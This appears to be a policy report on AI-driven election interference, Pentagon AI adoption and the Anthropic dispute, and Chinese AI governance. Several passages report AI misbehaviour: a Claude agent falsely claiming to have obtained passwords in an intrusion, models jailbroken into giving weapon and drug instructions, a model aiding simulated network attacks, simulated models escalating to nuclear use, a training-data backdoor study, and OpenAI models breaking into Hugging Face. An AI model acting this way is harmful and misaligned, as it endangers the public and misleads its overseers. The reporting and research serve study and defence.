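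Several research groups attributed the videos to Storm-1516, a Russian network that hires actors and uses AI to swap their faces for other people's. Copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

The morning after the videos appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to testers from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes the failure to a "data void", a period when a claim is circulating but no reliable source has yet examined it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the paper and once ran the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argues that a lie gains authority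 when a chatbot gives it as an answer. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

NewsGuard tested how the tools answer questions about the accusation, but the test doesn't show how many voters asked. The number could be large. In a survey cited in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), about two in five voters had received election information from an AI search summary, although only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

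Talarico won, becoming the first Democrat elected to the Senate from Texas since 1988 (Cobler (2026), in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*), though the video may have lost him some votes.

### What Russia, China and Iran did

Russia was the most active of the three in the midterms themselves. In October, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, described a classified report to journalists. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans* (2026), the report found that Moscow was using AI to undermine trust in candidates and in the election, but found no proven Russian attempt to hack voting systems or campaigns. The fake videos attacked the lawmakers' own party, but independent researchers had traced similar material to Russia.

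| State | What operators did in 2026 | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Fake videos about Talarico and Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio; deepfake celebrities telling people not to vote for Democrats | Over 1.3 million views for one Talarico post; many other counts inflated |
| China | Comments and cartoons against American data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement |
| Iran | Articles under the names of invented Western journalists | Nearly 100 articles in outlets around the world |

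The Chinese campaign bears on the wider argument about pace because it targeted American AI. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. A government that wants a rival to slow down can covertly encourage critics of AI in the rival country. But OpenAI builds data centres and gains if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. In its report, OpenAI described the concern about energy prices as genuine and found no sign that the campaign had shifted opinion. Politicians would be wrong to dismiss local objections just because a few fake accounts had repeated them.

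Not all foreign comment is interference. During New York's 2025 mayoral race, Chinese state media accounts repeated President Trump's attacks on Zohran Mamdani, according to CNN (2026). If those accounts were openly Chinese, their posts were public argument rather than interference.

Americans also used AI in their own political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. Measures aimed only at foreigners would not cover any of these advertisements.

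### Did it change votes?

View counts overstate how many people saw the Russian material. Bloomberg found that some bot posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts.

One video would be unlikely to decide an ordinary race, even if every view were genuine. The Democratic candidate in Texas in 2018, Beto O'Rourke, lost by about 220,000 votes. If the 857,000 views of the Talarico video all came from different Texas voters, the video would have to persuade 110,000 of them, or 13%, to switch sides to reverse a margin of that size. If the margin were only 1,000 votes, about one viewer in 1,700 would be enough.

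Research on earlier campaigns suggests that they change few people's views or votes. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked survey answers from the 2016 US election to what respondents could have seen on Twitter. It found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures, that exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracks Storm-1516, told NPR that "it is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever", but that an operation can reinforce beliefs people already hold. A study of opinions could also miss effects on turnout. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, thinks that material released late in an election campaign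 is meant to affect turnout by making people angry or afraid.

Talking with a chatbot appears to be more persuasive than reading a post. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that favoured one candidate. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about ten points.

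Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasiveness of 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. Extra training for persuasion made models as much as 51% more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

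These results don't contradict the older ones, because participants had agreed to spend several minutes in a political conversation and had no rival campaign trying to win them back. A foreign state can't easily create those conditions for millions of voters unless it controls a popular chatbot or runs convincing AI accounts that befriend people in private messages. Governments therefore have more reason to prepare for those methods than for large numbers of ordinary posts.

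### What the United States cut

Washington dismantled most of its system for detecting and exposing foreign influence before the midterms.

| Unit | Its work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated covert foreign campaigns | The Justice Department disbanded it in February 2025 |
| State Department's office on foreign information manipulation | Exposed propaganda operations abroad | The department closed it in April 2025 |
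| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Brought together the intelligence agencies' findings | The director of national intelligence gutted it |
| CISA's election team | Briefed states, tested their systems and identified some fakes publicly | The agency removed its specialists in elections and foreign influence |
| Election Security Group | Turned intelligence into warnings and helped to cut off operators' servers | It was absent in 2026, though the NSA named an election lead |

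PBS, KVIA, Karnowski and Smyth, and the Miami Herald describe some of these changes. Some effects were visible a year early, in November 2025, when CISA was largely absent from several states' elections. The agency had previously helped states prepare for threats ranging from foreign hackers to bomb hoaxes (OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025)).

State officials missed federal intelligence briefings most. Georgia's Republican secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said his state had received 30 federal threat briefings in 2020 and none in 2026, according to NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*. Minnesota hired private companies to replace federal security tests, but its secretary of state, Steve Simon, said intelligence briefings are "not something that we can just go to a store and buy".

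States also lost much of their ability to warn each other. Election offices shared information about attacks through a centre that the federal government used to fund. When the funding stopped, the centre began charging members, and its membership fell to less than 20% of its former level (Michigan Public (2026)). CyberScoop reports that states were relying on $45 million in federal election security grants, which is a third of the value of the AI advertisements that the Wesleyan project found.

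Some officials were not alarmed. Denny Hoskins, Missouri's Republican secretary of state, said he trusted the administration to handle attacks. Simon said that states were far better prepared than in 2016. Himes found no sign that foreign states could disrupt the voting itself or intended to. The federal government lost more of its capacity to expose influence operations. In October 2024, three federal agencies publicly blamed Russia for a fake video of someone destroying Trump ballots, a day after it began to spread. CISA did not answer a request for comment about the Talarico video, and university and private researchers identified its source instead.

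### The free speech argument for the cuts

The administration mainly justified the cuts publicly by saying that these units had begun policing Americans' opinions. A spokesperson for the Department of Homeland Security told NOTUS that CISA's budget under President Biden had concealed "censorship, branding, and electioneering". Trump and many Republicans in Congress argue that the agency violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by tracking election misinformation. The administration also wanted CISA to focus on protecting infrastructure.

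Officials had given critics grounds for concern. In 2020 CISA sent social media companies reports of false election claims, including claims made by Americans. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat such a report as an order. In a 2024 case about this kind of pressure, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not decide whether officials had gone too far.

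Warnings can also be wrong. Shortly before the 2020 US election, 51 former intelligence officials wrote in a letter that the release of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop had the marks of a Russian operation. Prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence in court. The letter was not a government warning, but it shows how a claim of foreign interference can discredit a true story just before people vote.

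This is a good argument for limiting what officials may ask platforms to remove, but a much weaker one for ending briefings to Georgia on foreign threats or no longer telling voters that a video came from Russia. Accurately attributing a video leaves it online and gives people another fact to judge it by. The administration could have banned removal requests and kept the briefings and public attributions.

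### Canada's warnings and other countries' laws

Canada keeps party politics out of the decision to warn voters. Under its Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, introduced in 2019, five senior civil servants decide during a campaign whether an incident threatens a free and fair election. If they think it does, they inform the party leaders and the election authority, and then tell the public.

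The panel has never made such an announcement. Its high threshold protects against false alarms but can leave voters uninformed. In 2021, the panel stayed silent while misleading claims about the Conservative MP Kenny Chiu spread in Chinese-language media, and Chiu lost his seat. In the 2025 election, a task force of security agencies regularly briefed the public and disclosed a campaign about Mark Carney on the Chinese app WeChat, even though it didn't meet the panel's threshold. Regular briefings seem better because officials can tell voters about a small operation without implying that the whole election is in danger.

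Canada also publishes threat assessments between elections. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025) counted 102 reported cases of generative AI used to interfere with or influence 41 elections in 2023 and 2024, up from one case in the previous two years. The Centre could not attribute most of the campaigns to anyone. It thought AI-enabled activity was "very unlikely" (a 10 to 30% chance) to fundamentally undermine Canada's next election. Even a 10% chance of that would justify considerable preparation.

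Other governments have passed laws that regulate deepfakes directly. South Korea bans realistic deepfakes in campaigning during the 90 days before an election. The EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they publish deepfakes, with lighter duties for satire and art. In California, a federal judge blocked most of a 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes because it acted "as a hammer instead of a scalpel", and later struck it down. Such laws mainly restrain domestic campaigns, since a Russian operator has no reason to obey them.

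Late action can be far more drastic than early action. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election two days before the final round, after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the leading candidate. An earlier public warning might not have prevented the annulment, but it would have harmed voters much less than losing an election did.

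### Do warnings and labels work?

Warnings that a specific claim is false work, at least in experiments. *Fact-Checker Warning Labels Are Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-Checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 experiments involving more than 14,000 Americans. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. The effects were smaller but still present among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

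Warnings help more the sooner they arrive. If nine in ten viewers see a warning along with a fake video, and it cuts their belief by 28%, total belief falls by 25%. If the warning arrives so late that only four in ten see it, total belief falls by 11%. In the Talarico case, about 12 hours passed before the large accounts picked up the claim. A team that already knew Storm-1516's methods might have issued a warning in that time, but a newly assembled one probably could not have.

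A label that only discloses the use of AI is less useful. Altay and Gilardi found in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (2024) that such labels made people doubt true headlines as well as false ones, and had only about a third of the effect of labelling a headline false. Putting warnings on only some false headlines can also mislead people, because they then find the unmarked ones more believable, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020).

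Nobody can reliably mark all AI-made material. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The same chatbots consistently rejected well-known election conspiracy theories. They therefore handle old falsehoods, which journalists have already investigated, better than new ones that appear in the last days of a campaign.

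### Which measures would slow AI down?

Threat briefings and public warnings need staff and money but don't delay any AI product. Early action conflicts with keeping pace when it applies to AI search and open-weight models.

AI search companies compete to answer questions about events that happened minutes ago, and a tool that declines may lose users to one that answers. In September, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms, but a month later their tools repeated the Talarico claim. Brandt wants chatbots to tell users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. Governments could also ask companies to test their tools on planted claims before each election and publish the results. That might delay a new search feature by a few weeks without stopping research on the next model.

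Stricter rules would restrict legitimate speech, because true allegations against candidates also begin with few sources. A chatbot that refused to discuss any accusation until major news organisations had covered it would have protected Talarico, but it would also protect a guilty candidate in the final week of a campaign. It would be fairer in both cases for the chatbot to note that no established outlet has confirmed the claim. In the United States, a law dictating chatbots' answers would probably meet the same objections as California's deepfake law, so publishing test results is safer.

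Open-weight models make interference operations harder to detect. OpenAI could read what the Chinese, Russian and Iranian operators were planning because they used its servers. It reports that China's strategy favours Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own machines, where no company can see the requests or close the account. Holding back future open-weight models would do little to prevent fake posts and images, since anyone can already download models good enough to make them.

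Testing a chatbot before release can miss how persuasive it could later become. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading closed one by training it further after its release, so a test of the original model would have missed the danger. As more operators run their own models, evidence of interference will increasingly come from social media companies, which see the accounts, and from intelligence agencies, which can sometimes see who is behind them. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry was weakening three weeks before the midterms.

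## How do armed forces weigh speed against reliability?

In January 2026 the Pentagon judged that adopting AI too slowly was a greater danger than adopting AI that doesn't behave as intended. The case for that judgment is good for software whose output people can check before they act on it. It is much weaker for weapons, because testing has seldom been the cause of their delays and has sometimes prevented very expensive mistakes.

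### The January strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first in a 9 January memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The memorandum gives no estimate of either risk.

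It changed three parts of the process:

- Testing: officials must remove "blockers" to rapid fielding, and the list of possible blockers includes testing and certification as well as slow hiring and contracting.
- Approval: a new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute.
- Procurement: suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release, and AI contracts must allow "any lawful use".

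The board could have wide effects because many of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are department policy. Directive 3000.09, for example, requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Congress requires realistic operational tests before a major weapon enters full production, and the board can't waive that requirement.

The strategy also affects managers' incentives to be careful. They must report each month on how quickly their projects deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The unclassified text sets no measure of errors or accidents, so a manager who delays a project to fix a fault must report a slower deployment without a measure that shows the benefit of the fix.

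Hegseth has kept pressing for speed. In November he issued guidance meant to make it faster to approve weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Officials are also working to short deadlines to set up the Autonomous Warfare Command he has proposed (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

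### Why armies hurry

AI can save armed forces a lot of staff time. A 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts intelligence and helps to choose targets. About 20 people did targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison doesn't show whether the smaller team chose fewer wrong targets. The US military has since acknowledged using AI in a war, with people making the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

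Cyber defence may leave no time for people to decide. In the largely automated intrusion of 2025, the attackers' AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic, whose Claude model the attackers used, also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. An attacker can ignore such errors and try again, but a defender can tolerate fewer of them, because an AI system that wrongly shuts down a healthy network during a battle helps the enemy.

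The third argument is that the enemy won't wait. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight raises its chance of a hit from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army that held the software back for another year of testing would need five times as many drones per hit during that year.

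### What can go wrong

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software. Leaving the final decision to a person gives little protection if that person has no time or reason to doubt the machine.

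AI advisers could also make a crisis worse. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight countries in simulated crises. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and no government had given them any authority. Military testers should look for this failure, but the experiment can't show how often it would occur with today's models.

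An adversary might tamper with a model before an army buys it. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, Britain's AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents in the training data could plant a backdoor in a small model or one about 20 times larger. The backdoor just made the model produce gibberish when its input contained a certain phrase, but even that could do harm at a critical moment in a battle. An ordinary test would probably miss the backdoor because the testers wouldn't know the phrase.

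Commanders can also trust AI too much or too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on national security decisions and found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to defer to it. People with more experience relied on it more sensibly. The participants weren't soldiers, but the finding raises a concern about a strategy that gives AI models to three million military and civilian staff as quickly as possible.

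### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known dispute over AI was partly about reliability. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under contracts that limited its use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop every limit. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't account for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

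At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might endanger national security by sabotaging or compromising military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Anthropic as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits.

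Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. No secretary had previously applied that designation to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The Pentagon had a serious argument for refusing the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, points to commanders' uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. A model that refuses an order in combat has failed, just as if it had given a wrong answer. In civilian work, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

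The military version gave Anthropic much less control. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its two bans, which existed only in the contract. Nobody disputes the Pentagon's right to choose whose AI it buys, and it could have moved to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The label went much further, because Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

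Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement statute | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished a critic, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models | The Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude in its systems as a security risk |

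The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including those that contractors run for it, but doesn't revive the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

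Meanwhile the Pentagon was removing Claude. On 6 March its chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 2 September, to finish, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). In early October, about seven months after the removal began, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

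Michael said troops liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. But he was defending his own decision, and a fast or popular model isn't necessarily accurate. One official told Vincent they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because those systems don't let staff build AI agents. Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A second supplier would have sped up the withdrawal and given the Pentagon an alternative if tests had found a serious fault in Claude.

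### The June memorandum

President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies on 5 June. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their missions depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. The rule covers subcontractors too. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days.

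CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* treats this provision as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memo's text is less clear, because it refers to a company's "capability" to prevent use. Anthropic had a contractual right to do so but no technical means of enforcing it. An agency could argue that a right to sue or to end the contract is such a capability. The question hardly matters for the Pentagon, because the January strategy already requires its contracts to allow any lawful use, but it matters more for other agencies.

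Observers disagree about whether the memorandum makes military AI safer. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a turn towards caution because the memorandum requires rigorous testing and forbids unlawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it only pays lip service to civil liberties. Both are partly right. Trump restored testing as an explicit duty, five months after Hegseth had listed it among possible blockers. But he also revoked President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, and a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to the law, which Anthropic had criticised for permitting too much.

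The memorandum left much to later documents. It gave agencies until early October to submit standard test methods and the Pentagon until early September to update Directive 3000.09. Officials and experts can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the update has to deal with that basic disagreement.

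The ban on unapproved changes should help testers, because their results apply only to the version they tested. For the same reason, each new model needs new tests, and the January strategy allows just 30 days from public release to deployment. Under Executive Order 14409, officials may get a model some weeks earlier. If military tests took six months, American forces would always be using models six months old. Chinese models trail American ones by three to eight months, so a Chinese army that skipped testing could then have models about as good.

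### What is known about China

China's armed forces are adopting AI as well, but outsiders learn about it mostly from tenders, trade shows and journals. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle powered by DeepSeek's AI that could provide combat support by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Neither report shows that fighting units use these systems or that the assessments were sound.

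Chinese specialists also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that defence experts worried about data, communications and testing. China last fought a major war in 1979, so it has little combat data for training or testing systems. The Pentagon's strategy lists two decades of such data among America's advantages.

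In the June memorandum, Trump accused America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. Bresnick's findings suggest that at least some Chinese experts are more careful. If both armies fear unreliable weapons, the race to field them may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. But these experts don't decide what China buys, and their journal articles predate today's models. China also has less reason to wait for reliable AI in cyberattacks, where errors do the attacker little harm. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official whom Klare quotes, thinks Beijing may be closer to its own version of Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

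### Does testing cause delay or prevent withdrawal?

For weapons, the evidence favours testing. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in 2015 that independent oversight of operational tests had caused few serious disputes and added only limited cost and delay. Most of those programmes took many years, however, and a two-month delay that matters little in a ten-year aircraft programme would take up a large part of an AI model's useful life.

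Field tests of the Army's augmented-reality goggles delayed their delivery, but spared the Army from having to withdraw thousands of pairs that made soldiers ill. Microsoft won a contract worth up to $21.9 billion to supply the goggles in 2021. The next year, the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste the full amount on equipment soldiers might not want to use. In the field tests, the goggles gave many soldiers headaches, nausea or eyestrain. Congress then refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 pairs and provided $40 million for a better version.

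Testing time depends heavily on what the system does. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a system that fails once in 1,000 uses has about a 5% chance of passing that many. A program that summarises reports can complete 3,000 trials in 50 hours at one a minute, if someone can mark the answers quickly. No army can afford 3,000 live missile firings, so weapons testers rely on simulations, which may not cover what an enemy does next. The Pentagon's 30-day target is therefore realistic for much office and analysis software but not for a weapon that chooses its own targets.

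Even a well-tested weapon can fail when soldiers use it in a new way. In February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, far longer than the Army had expected. A rounding error in its clock had grown to a third of a second, and a Scud missile travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The battery searched for an incoming Scud in the wrong place, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers. Israel had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the Army had already written a correction, but it didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

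## How does China weigh AI development against security?

China has stricter controls than the United States on what AI services may tell its public, but it does little to keep dangerous abilities out of the models its companies publish. In late 2026, official warnings about losing control of AI grew stronger, and one leading company deliberately weakened its model's hacking skills. There is no sign yet that either development has slowed China's progress in AI.

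### The official formula

Chinese officials describe their policy as balancing "development and security". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase covers power station accidents, foreign spying and chatbots that criticise the Communist Party. *Work Together to Build a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), published in the Party's theory journal Qiushi, typically calls for giving industry reasonable room to experiment while setting red lines and keeping AI under human control.

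The formula doesn't settle what to do when the two aims conflict. Zhong Yan (2026) comes closer to an answer in *Who Should Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, published on the journal's website after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Zhong accepts that loss of control is a real risk. Zhong criticises the EU for strict rules that hold back innovation and the United States for paying too little attention to safety. Zhong recommends speeding up regulation while development continues, and never refusing to develop or use AI.

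Official targets also favour development. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years, according to China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and politics. A provincial official can show progress towards that target more easily than progress in preventing accidents. The group says provinces constantly ignored environmental rules during the economic boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

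### Rules for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, enforces most of the rules. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before offering the service to the public. The rules exempt research and any system that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without going through this process.

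Regulators put the formula into numbers in a 2024 technical standard. In one test, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. In another, it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of permitted questions, including some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

Labelling rules that followed in September 2025 require providers to put visible labels on AI-made material that could mislead people, and hidden labels in the metadata of AI-made files. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users. Users can ask for a version without the visible label if they accept responsibility for using it properly, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

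Officials enforce these rules. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had filed with the regulator. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed more than 960,000 pieces of content.

### Does political control also prevent catastrophes?

Only one of China's main measures deals directly with the gravest risks, and it is voluntary.

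| Measure | Main purpose | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and filing of public services | Keep forbidden political content and other harmful answers from the public | Yes |
| Labelling | Prevent deception and fraud | Yes |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, revised 2025 | Guide companies on many risks, including weapons and loss of control | No |

China Media Project doubts the motives behind the framework. It quotes an expert interpretation, published with the document, that says the aim is to "gain international trust in safety and compliance" so that Chinese AI can expand abroad. This doesn't show that the framework is insincere, because a government can want both safe products and foreign customers. But companies face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

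Tests of Chinese models show that political control can be separate from protection against misuse. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic but highly censored in Chinese, at a rate similar to that of the most censored Chinese model the agency had tested. This suggests that the censorship was meant mainly for Chinese readers and wasn't part of a general effort to prevent harmful answers.

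China Media Project's researchers used an old trick to get around the safeguards on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Within about five minutes, both models gave them instructions for making dangerous drugs and weapons. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. The researchers tried only a few prompts on models from 2025, so the results can't be used to rank whole countries.

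Government tests of newer models found the same weakness in hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. In a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of an attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the agencies still judged it able to attack small, poorly defended companies on its own once given access to their networks.

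China's rules are a likely reason for the difference. Companies have to satisfy a regulator that checks the answers their models give the Chinese public, but no comparable body makes them show that a model won't help a foreign hacker. Distillation may also contribute, because it doesn't copy safeguards.

### Who argues for more caution?

The best-known Chinese supporters of action on catastrophic risks belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes. They include Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace the group's origins to a few scientists who began to worry about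 AI in the late 2010s. International meetings, especially the 2023 summit in Britain, helped make the subject respectable in Beijing.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations, with Tsinghua University at its centre. Its main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it was testing frontier models itself. Some members do run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but outsiders can't always judge how good these tests are. Another member, a research centre under the industry ministry, has little connection with AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be included to represent development interests.

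Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports CnAISDA more because it wants a role in international AI talks than because it fears catastrophe. That would limit the group's power to slow a Chinese company, though its members can still influence leaders from within. The researchers saw signs of this in a speech by President Xi Jinping. In a July 2026 speech, Xi listed awareness of risk and keeping AI controllable second among four principles, after open innovation.

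Other commentators treat dangerous abilities as achievements. In September, Zhou Li (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, celebrated the open-weight models of three Chinese companies, partly because Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding software flaws. Zhou presented the score as putting China first in the world and didn't mention that anyone, including a criminal, could download the model.

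### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, in which Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves, AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

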